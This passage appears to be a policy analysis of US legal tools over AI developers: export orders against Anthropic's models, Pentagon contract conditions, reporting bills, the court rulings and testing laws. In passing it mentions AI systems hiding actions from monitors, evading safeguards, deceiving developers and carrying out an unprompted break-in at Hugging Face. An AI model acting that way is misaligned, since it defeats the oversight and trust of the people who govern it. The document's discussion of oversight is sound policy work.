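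Mayer Brown also points out that Lutnick did not name any item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. If he had cited a particular kind of intrusion software, Anthropic could have tested whether Fable 5 helped people build it and perhaps blocked only those requests.

The government can reply that BIS has long been able to control items that no list covers, as Akin Gump explained, and that in 2012 it created a special category for them. An is-informed letter is useful partly because a dangerous product may appear before officials have listed it. That is a good argument for issuing an emergency order, but a much weaker one for not explaining the order's technical basis.

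Anthropic also had a possible defense under the exception for software already widely available to the public. It is unclear whether the exception covers Fable 5, because the public could use the model but not download it.

### What the emerging-technology power allows

Section 1758 gives the government its clearest support for acting by letter. The section allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for ...", which means Congress expected Commerce to notify individual companies before writing a general rule.

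But that sentence covers only technology that agencies have identified through the section's public-comment process. Anthropic released the models three days before the order, so agencies could not have taken comments on them by name. In a letter posted by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), the House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the process and, if not, why it did not have to.

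In 2018, Commerce asked the public about emerging technologies in general, but it proposed no controls in that notice, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls*. Commerce might argue that this general request was enough. If it were, Commerce could control almost any new technology without asking anyone about it again.

Section 744.22(b) avoids this problem because it requires no public comment. But the rule concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, and Lutnick restricted users everywhere. The government's best answer is that people can easily hide their location online, so a ban on Chinese customers alone might not stop a Chinese intelligence officer who used a front company in Canada. That could justify strict identity checks, but it is a weaker reason to require a license for Anthropic's own foreign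 engineers, whose identities the company already knew.

Another possible limit is that section 1758 does not allow controls on technology covered by a sanctions-law exemption for "informational materials", such as books and films. Congress wrote the exemption into section 1758 by cross-reference, although the Harvard Law Review essay describes it as a limit that export regulations lack. A court that considered Fable 5 or its answers to be informational materials could therefore rule out one of Lutnick's two grounds.

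### What review a company can get

Kessler testified that the order went through no interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but an is-informed letter does not require their formal approval. This is a reasonable answer for section 744.22(b), but it does not settle whether the order needed review under section 1758, which has its own interagency process.

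A company that receives a letter can apply for a license, negotiate, or sue. Lutnick explained how Anthropic could apply, but Anthropic's sudden loss of business made negotiation more urgent. The company had also filed confidentially to go public, so a long dispute would have been especially costly. Even a successful lawsuit might have taken longer than 18 days.

Suing is difficult because ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

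Legion, which has employees in Canada, said the loss of Fable 5 threatened its survival. It argued that the order exceeded every power the government could claim. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had drawn on this doctrine in February when it struck down Trump's emergency tariffs.

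Commerce could have answered that Congress clearly authorized is-informed letters and that courts should be cautious about second-guessing security judgments. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), and no court decided the matter. Commerce and the next developer to receive such a letter will therefore have no ruling to rely on.

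### How strong a precedent it is

The episode gives supporters of using defense bills strong evidence that such bills can reach private AI developers. Anthropic could not have escaped the order by giving up government contracts. Commerce got a product taken offline within hours and a new safeguard added within about two weeks, using a power Congress had created eight years earlier.

The action against Anthropic may also have influenced other developers. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they skip voluntary government testing before release. President Trump's June 2 order setting up that testing had ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later Anthropic faced a license requirement backed by criminal penalties.

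It is much weaker evidence that such a law makes AI safer. If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier blocks help that people can easily get elsewhere. Organizations that used Mythos 5 to find and fix security flaws lost access to it for at least two weeks. The commitment to give officials earlier access to future models may be more valuable, but its exact terms remain secret, so the public cannot judge how demanding it is.

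The lack of a standard for issuing and lifting orders is a more serious weakness. Congress wrote in ECRA's statement of policy that administering export controls well requires people "inside and outside the United States Government" to understand clearly which items are controlled. In June, a rival developer could not have learned from any public document which abilities or jailbreaks would lead to an order, or how to get one lifted. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they help an attacker, how many kinds of attack they allow, and how easily people can find and use them. That would be a sensible start, but Commerce has not adopted it.

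The lack of a standard also makes favoritism hard to rule out. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after their dispute over military uses, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. These facts don't prove retaliation, and the Amazon report gave officials a real reason to look into Fable 5. A written finding based on published criteria would have made it easier to tell whether the order was retaliation or a response to that report.

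Members of both parties objected to how Commerce had acted. In an August letter, five Democratic senators asked for public criteria, a list of the legal powers the administration planned to use, and a way for companies to respond and appeal (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if American ones could go offline without notice. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts.

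Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to add options between doing nothing and ordering a shutdown. For a narrow jailbreak, officials could require a fix and monitoring. They could reserve emergency orders for acute threats and would have to justify each one in writing within 30 days. The June dispute might then have ended with the same classifier, without either model going offline.

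### Models offered only to Americans

The June order stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users. If the company had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept serving US citizens and permanent residents in the United States without a license. Developers now have a good reason to build such checks, and if they do, a similar order would have less effect inside the country.

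The phrase "transfer (in-country)" in Lutnick's letter does not change this, because in export law it means a change of user or use within a foreign country, not a sale within the United States.

A developer that tried to serve only Americans would still face some export controls. Engineers on work visas could not handle a controlled model's weights without a license, and an American business customer would have to keep its own foreign employees away from the model. ECRA also lets the government restrict Americans' support for foreign military-intelligence services (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). That power could apply to a developer that helped such a service, but probably not to one with ordinary American customers.

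The order would therefore largely not apply to a model used only by citizens and permanent residents inside the United States. For example, Anthropic would not have needed an export license to provide the model to an American in Ohio who used the same jailbreak to attack a hospital there.

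## Whether Pentagon purchasing conditions can discipline AI companies

Through purchase conditions, the Pentagon can require a developer that wants its business to secure a model, even if only Americans use that model. An export license matters only when a foreign country or foreign person is involved. In 2026, senators proposed two bills that would use such conditions to make AI suppliers report on their security and on dangerous model behavior.

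The Pentagon used the same power that year to press developers to drop their own limits on military use. Anthropic refused, and the department excluded its models. The effect of a purchase condition therefore depends on how much the company needs the customer and on what the customer wants.

### The case for using buying power

To sell to the military, AI companies have already accepted demanding conditions that no general AI law required. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it for operational use.

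Developers also want Pentagon contracts. Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees Versions of FY 2026 NDAA* covers four AI contracts, worth up to $200 million each, that the Pentagon had announced by July 14, 2025. Vincent reported that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the department's classified networks.

Supporters hope that standards set for the Pentagon will spread to a company's other products. This is plausible for security, because the same engineers and servers often handle both Pentagon and commercial products. If a developer starts vetting everyone who can copy its model weights, its commercial customers benefit too. Such spread is less plausible for model behavior, because a developer can give different customers different versions. Anthropic gave national-security users a separate model, Claude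 Gov, with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. A developer could likewise add a safeguard only to the Pentagon's version.

Purchase conditions also have a simple legal basis, since the government can generally choose its suppliers. Even Judge Rita Lin, who ruled against the Pentagon in Anthropic's California lawsuit, wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor.

### From statute to signed contract

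A purchase condition in a defense bill does nothing to a company on the day it becomes law. It normally goes through five steps:

1. **Congress gives an order.** Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June bill, S. 4656, would give the defense secretary 90 days to issue guidance to AI contractors and 180 days to update the acquisition rules, according to PolicyRisk.
2. **Officials write a clause.** They usually publish a draft for public comment, though they can issue an interim rule first if the matter is urgent.
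3. **Contracting officers add the clause to contracts.** New contracts are easy. Changing an existing one usually takes both sides' agreement, which matters for S. 4656 because it would cover existing contracts too.
4. **The main contractor passes the clause on.** If the clause requires it, the contractor must put the same terms in its subcontracts. Procurement lawyers call this flow-down.
5. **The department enforces it.** Besides withholding payment or ending the contract, the government can bar a company from all federal contracts for a time.

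Any of these steps can fail. The Defense Department took more than five years to begin the second step for the circuit-board restrictions in the FY2021 act.

Flow-down, which extends contract terms to subcontractors, is especially important for AI because developers often supply the Pentagon through other companies. The department has used Claude Gov through partners' platforms since March 2025. A reporting clause that applied only to the partner would bind a company that did not train the model and may not know who can copy its weights.

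The Pentagon also buys many prototypes through "other transactions", agreements that are mostly exempt from the standard contracting rules. Its 2025 award to OpenAI was one of these. A bill that changed the standard rules could therefore miss some of the largest AI suppliers unless it explicitly covered other transactions too.

The strongest enforcement tool is the False Claims Act, a general law against defrauding the government. Falsely certifying compliance can be fraud, while filing a report late may only be a breach of contract. A company that knowingly lies about its compliance to get paid can owe three times the government's losses. An employee who knows about the lie can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

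### What the Banks–Gillibrand bill would require

The October bill from Senators Jim Banks and Gillibrand is formally the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. It would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more. Vincent describes four main duties:

| Duty | What the company must tell the Pentagon | When |
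|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Its security practices, who has access to model weights and training, suspected serious incidents, and past cases of a model evading safeguards or acting without a prompt | As the new rules provide |
| Certification | That its earlier disclosures are still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |
| Incident report | National-security incidents, such as theft of model weights | Within 72 hours of discovery |
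| Vulnerability and behavior report | Serious weaknesses in a model, or worrying conduct by it | Within seven days of finding the problem material |

If security staff at a developer with a $150 million contract discover at 9 a.m. on Monday that an engineer has copied a model's weights to a personal drive, the company must tell the Pentagon by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Defense contractors already have the same 72 hours to report many cyber incidents.

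On the same Monday, the company's testers notice that a new model sometimes hides its actions from the software that monitors it. The company has seven days to report this, but they begin when it decides that the behavior is material, or serious enough to matter, not when the testers first see it. If managers debated the results for a month, the Pentagon could learn about them five weeks after the test. The new rules could limit this delay by also setting a deadline for the decision.

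The certification is probably the bill's most useful part. It would make someone at the company check the disclosures at least four times a year, and a knowingly false certificate could lead to a fraud case. That frequency also suits an industry that releases new models every few months.

As Vincent describes it, the bill would mainly require developers to report information, and would pair those reports with voluntary security guidance. A developer with weak security could comply by describing that security accurately. The Pentagon could then refuse to buy from that developer again, but none of the duties Vincent describes would require it to.

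Gillibrand's June bill uses the same two deadlines (Defense One, 2026) but goes into more detail about tampering. It covers unauthorized changes to training data, system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), safety filters and monitoring systems (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). A contractor would therefore have to report an employee who secretly disabled a safety filter, even if nobody stole anything.

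The House has considered only the voluntary half of the October bill. Representative Ronny Jackson's amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee, has no dollar threshold, so its guidance would also apply to small AI contractors. It would also have the Pentagon assess insider threats within a year and report to Congress by July 2028. Banks has said he worked on a reporting duty for AI contractors in the NDAA, according to Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. If negotiators kept only the guidance, the final act could address insider threats without requiring companies to report anything.

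### Section 889 and the FY2026 security framework

Section 889 of the FY2019 NDAA shows that a purchase condition can cover what a contractor uses as well as what it sells. Its first part bars federal agencies from buying certain Chinese telecommunications and video equipment, including products from Huawei and ZTE. Its second part, in force since August 2020, bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses such equipment as an important part of any system.

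The second part applies even when the equipment has nothing to do with the government's work. A Denver software company with a $50,000 Navy contract could lose it for running its own warehouse on a Huawei network. A company that wants federal contracts must therefore change how it runs its whole business.

Section 889 is also stricter on timing than the AI bills. The original contract clause gave companies one business day to report banned equipment they discovered. But it passed down to subcontractors only the ban on supplying the equipment, not the ban on using it. It also required only a "reasonable inquiry" into what a company used, not an audit. Officials published the rule for the ban on use only a month before it took effect.

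Section 1513 of the FY2026 act has the Pentagon write an AI security framework and then apply it to contractors.

| | Section 889 | Section 1513 | Banks–Gillibrand bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that contract with any federal agency | The Pentagon's AI contractors | Companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more |
| What they must do | Stop using certain Chinese equipment | Follow security practices that the Pentagon chooses | Report practices, incidents and model behavior |
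| Does it reach work for other customers? | Yes | Depends on the framework | Partly, since it covers the company's security practices |
| How much do officials decide? | Little, because Congress named the companies | A lot, including whether to amend the contracting rules | A fair amount, because the secretary writes the rules |

Section 1513 and the Banks–Gillibrand bill would work better together than alone. Section 1513's framework could specify how a contractor should protect its model weights, and the bill's reports could show whether it had done so.

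Congress could also copy section 889 more closely by barring agencies from buying from any developer that trains a frontier model without meeting a set security standard, even if the developer never offers that model to the government. This would cover in-house research models, which the usual purchase condition misses. Neither of Gillibrand's bills does this.

A purchasing rule for AI safety would be much harder to write than section 889, which names Huawei, because Congress cannot list every unsafe way to store or test a model. Companies could also replace a Huawei router with another brand, usually for much less than their federal business was worth. A developer whose model fails a safety standard may have no equally easy substitute.

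### What a Pentagon contract is worth to a developer

The 2025 AI contracts are large for ordinary software purchases but small for the companies that won them. Anthropic's two-year agreement was worth up to $200 million, or an average of at most $100 million a year. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put that company's annualized revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. A contract paying $100 million a year would add at most half of 1 percent to that.

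Purchasing conditions can get AI developers to file reports, install locks and run background checks, but probably not to accept a long pause. For a rough estimate, suppose a developer has a Pentagon contract worth $100 million a year. If the Banks–Gillibrand reports cost $5 million a year to prepare, the developer would pay that to keep the contract. But if the contract required a six-month delay to a new model that would earn $2 billion a year, the developer would lose about $1 billion in sales, ten times the contract's yearly value, and would give up the contract.

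The Pentagon has other kinds of influence. A company may value the prestige of military work or hope for much larger contracts later. The department's suppliers matter even more, because many of them are also AI customers. Anthropic told the court that losing all business with federal agencies and defense contractors could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly ceiling of the company's own Pentagon agreement.

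That estimate came from Anthropic, which had a reason to emphasize the harm. But more than 100 business customers did contact the company about the Pentagon's actions, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard Anthropic's second lawsuit, gave the harm less weight in April, describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

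Congress could give a safety condition more force by following the second part of section 889 and barring federal contractors from using a model whose developer did not meet the standard. The developer would risk losing thousands of customers instead of one, so the rule would work almost like a direct duty to meet the standard. It would also burden small contractors, who would have to find out which model powers every piece of software they use.

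The Pentagon can also depend on its AI suppliers. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a security risk, he also said the company would keep serving the department for up to six months. If the department needs that long to replace a model, it may hesitate to end a contract over a late report.

### Who can stay outside

Like any purchase condition, the October bill would not bind a developer that never sells to the Pentagon or one whose contract has ended. It could also miss three other cases:

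- **Developers with smaller deals.** A $99 million contract falls below the threshold. So might two contracts of $60 million each, unless the rules add them together.
- **Developers that sell through others.** A cloud company could hold the large contract while the developer supplies the model to it. The rules would have to say which of them must report.
- **Models kept away from the Pentagon.** The bill ties its reporting rules to the department's own security, so a contractor could argue that they do not cover an experimental model used only by its own researchers.

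The Hugging Face break-in shows why models kept in-house matter, because an unreleased OpenAI model carried it out. OpenAI is a Pentagon supplier, so the bill could well cover the company. The bill's list of concerning behavior includes autonomous actions that nobody prompted, which describes the incident well. But the defense secretary would decide whether contractors must report such actions by models they have never supplied to the department.

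A developer can fall outside the bill if the Pentagon stops using its products. This could happen to Anthropic if the Pentagon finishes removing Claude from its systems, even though Anthropic is one of the developers that worries Congress most. Its Mythos model was one of Banks's reasons for seeking stronger oversight in the spring.

### How the Pentagon used its leverage against Anthropic

The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, so that name appears in the court cases. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. This term lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer objects.

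Anthropic had already relaxed its rules for the Pentagon, allowing uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

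| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term |
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refused |
| February 27 | President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do business with the company |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
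| March 26 | Lin temporarily blocked the February orders and one of two versions of the designation |

Hegseth also threatened the opposite measure, which was to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. That would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

The Pentagon had a real interest in knowing before an operation whether a supplier's terms forbid the task. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but that a vendor the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation.

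The evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model was weak. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions. The government later changed its argument, saying that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

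An ordinary customer who disliked these terms would have bought from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The designation went much further than switching suppliers, and it may have been partly a bargaining tactic. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

In May, eight other companies signed agreements accepting the term the Pentagon wanted, which allows "lawful operational use". This is good evidence that buying power can change what AI companies agree to, but here it helped remove a limit that one developer considered necessary for safety.

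### The conflicting court rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One was 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress enacted in the FY2011 NDAA. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which requires challenges to be filed in the D.C. Circuit.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Federal district court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
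| Whose actions create the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the Pentagon suspect bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon violate the Constitution? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The exclusion stands, by a 2-1 vote |

Lin found that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, and not at a supplier that openly insists on certain terms. She also found serious procedural faults. Under the department's own rules, its intelligence chief should have written the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth did not discuss milder steps in his notices to Congress, although the law requires it. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment.

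The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The ban he tried to impose by order was even broader than the second part of section 889 and would have required authorization from Congress.

The D.C. Circuit's majority read the 2018 act much more broadly. Under its reading, "manipulate" could mean simply to control a system skillfully, and "deny" could mean to decline to allow something, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." It also found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude presented a risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*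 (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the 2018 act to stop deceptive and deliberately subversive conduct. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement, since a court could reasonably decide that "an adversary" must be hostile and that "any person" need not be. The wording cannot explain why the courts also disagree about the First Amendment, which is the same in both courts. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it, but it has no legal basis for telling a contractor to stop using Claude in unrelated work.

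On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, as reported in Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

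The court had not decided by November 20, and no decision had been reported by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. In three major cases since 2018, the D.C. Circuit has reversed its own earlier rulings in favor of the executive branch.

### What the rulings mean for safety conditions

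If the September ruling stands, developers will take a risk when they write safety limits into Pentagon contracts. For example, a developer might want the right to suspend a model if it discovers the model deceiving its operators. The Pentagon could argue that this right lets the developer "deny" the use of a military system. Under the majority's reading, the developer's good motive would not be a defense.

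The ruling could also discourage honest reporting. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would require contractors to tell the Pentagon when a model evades its safeguards. The Pentagon could use such a report to fix the problem or to justify excluding the company. A developer that had seen what happened to Anthropic might be slow to decide that a worrying test result was material, and the bill's seven-day deadline would not start until the developer made that decision.

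Congress could reduce both risks through a defense bill. It could bar the Pentagon from excluding a supplier merely for reporting a problem in good faith. It could also write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, so that they would apply to contracts allowing "any lawful use" even if suppliers didn't insist on them. These changes would mostly govern the Pentagon's own conduct, so committee jurisdiction would probably not be an obstacle.

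## Whether Congress can require security testing of commercial models

The Banks–Gillibrand bill would make large Pentagon suppliers report what their own testers find. A testing law would go further by having someone outside the company examine the model. No federal law requires outside testing of commercial models. The government already tests many frontier models with their developers' consent. Since 2024, several members of Congress have proposed requiring some form of testing.

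### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute. It announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

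The new agreements cover tests before and after a model's release. Developers may provide versions with some safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains. These versions are useful because a tester who gets only refusals cannot tell whether the model has a dangerous skill.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows that the government can secure a delayed release and more testing without a testing law, if the developer agrees. The administration was worried about the model's hacking capabilities, and OpenAI agreed to a limited preview of about two weeks. Only government-approved partners could use the model while CAISI ran more tests, Lau and colleagues report.

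OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to the public. A White House official said the administration had not formally approved the release, and that "no such permission is required or granted". If CAISI had found a serious problem and OpenAI had disagreed, officials could have asked for more time under the agreement but could not have required it. To force a delay, they would have needed another power, such as the export controls that Commerce had used against Anthropic two weeks before the preview began.

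### The executive orders and the industry accord

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a more formal system. It has three main parts:

- A classified process measures how well AI models can hack.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
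- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

The order covers only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Commerce has a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some people in the White House wanted mandatory tests, but that David Sacks secured a voluntary system and the 30-day limit.

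The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

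Trump signed another AI order on September 29. It replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and does not concern testing. CAISI is therefore now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most pending bills use its old name.

On the same day, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short accord with the president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

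1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

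The accord creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "a start". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

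The accord could make a testing law easier to pass, because companies that already pay for outside audits have less reason to fight a requirement. The accord's text says that its measures may become law. But the accord could also give Congress an excuse to wait. As Mascellino describes it, the outside auditor reports to the board, so the government and the public might never learn of a bad result.

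### The 2023 reporting duty

In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require AI developers to report test results. Besides letting the government direct production, the act lets officials demand information from companies in order to study the industries that defense depends on.

Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on that second power. It applied to powerful general-purpose models, at first those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers had to tell the Commerce Department about:

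- Their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack
- Who held the model weights, and how they protected them
- The results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful

Until official testing guidance was ready, the last item included any tests a company had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons or hacking, or could copy itself. The order did not let the government run the tests itself.

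Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but never finalized it. NOTUS reported that technology groups had threatened to challenge the order. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. No court decided whether a power to survey industry supports a permanent duty to report on safety. Opponents could have argued that it does not, and the government could have replied that the military depends on AI and needs to know how secure it is.

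The episode shows that a president can impose a reporting duty without a new law and that the next president can end it in a day. The Defense Production Act is also a weak enforcement tool here. A company that willfully refuses to give information faces a fine of at most $10,000, although the person responsible can go to prison for up to a year.

### The three strictest proposals

Three proposals would put binding obligations on developers.

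| | Romney–Reed framework (2024) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | FRONTIER Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Above 10^26 operations, if general-purpose or meant for a hazardous field | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations, with assessments only for the largest developers |
| Tester | A federal oversight body | The Energy Department | Private assessors that Commerce licenses |
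| Hazards | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats | Weapons use, loss of control, scheming, attacks on infrastructure, and harm to civil liberties and jobs | Help with weapons, crimes and cyberattacks without human oversight, and escape from control |
| Timing | Before release | Before release | At least every six months, including for models used in-house |
| If the model does badly | No license, or a license for limited release | No automatic consequence | A report to Commerce, and suspension if the danger is imminent |
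| Penalty | Left open | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Latest action | A related bill expired in January 2025 | No vote, despite the sponsors' request for one | Sent to House committees in July 2026 |

The framework from Senators Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, is the only one of the three that would require developers to get permission before releasing any covered model. Two other senators, Jerry Moran and Angus King, joined them. A low-risk model could be licensed for open release, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers. In December 2024 the group introduced a bill to create a review office in the Commerce Department, but that Congress ended two weeks later and Romney retired. Reed, who has already supported licensing, is now one of the four armed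 services leaders who negotiate the final NDAA.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department. They would have to hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request, and could not release the model if they refused. But the bill does not set a passing score, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly on every test. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

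### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much more detailed and puts developers into three groups:

| Developer | Size over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety plan, hire an auditor every year, and regularly tell Commerce about risks from in-house models |
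| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed assessor |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety plan. The licensed assessor has the harder job of judging whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is more a judgment than a test result, and two competent assessors could easily disagree.

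A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Companies must report a broader range of critical incidents, including the theft of model weights and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that significantly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

If an assessor reports on March 1 that a developer's monitoring is too weak, the developer has until March 15 to tell the assessor what it will do. The assessor then has a week to give an opinion on the response, and by March 31 the developer must report to Commerce and publish a redacted copy of the assessment. The bill does not directly require the developer to make the recommended changes, although Commerce could write rules that do. Until it does, the main pressure on the developer would come from publicity and the possibility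 of an emergency order.

The assessments would also start slowly. Suppose the next Congress enacted the same text on July 1, 2027:

1. Commerce would have until late December 2027 to write the licensing rules.
2. If it licensed the first assessor in mid-2028, the very large developers would have until mid-2029 to hire one.
3. The first required reports might arrive at the end of 2029.

If Commerce never licensed an assessor, the duty to hire one would never begin. An administration that disliked the law could stall this part of it without asking Congress to repeal anything. Commerce could also raise the size thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so the law might not cover a small company that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

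### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or in-house use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even without an assessment. A person who willfully violated such an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The process would be much more orderly than the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026:

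| | The June letter | An order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | About 90 minutes to comply | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent |
| Reasons | No technical details, according to Anthropic | A preliminary basis at first, and a written factual finding for a final order |
| Way out | Apply for a license or negotiate | The order must state what would get it lifted |
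| Time limit | None announced | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Congress | House members had to write in with questions | Commerce must send committees a copy within three days |

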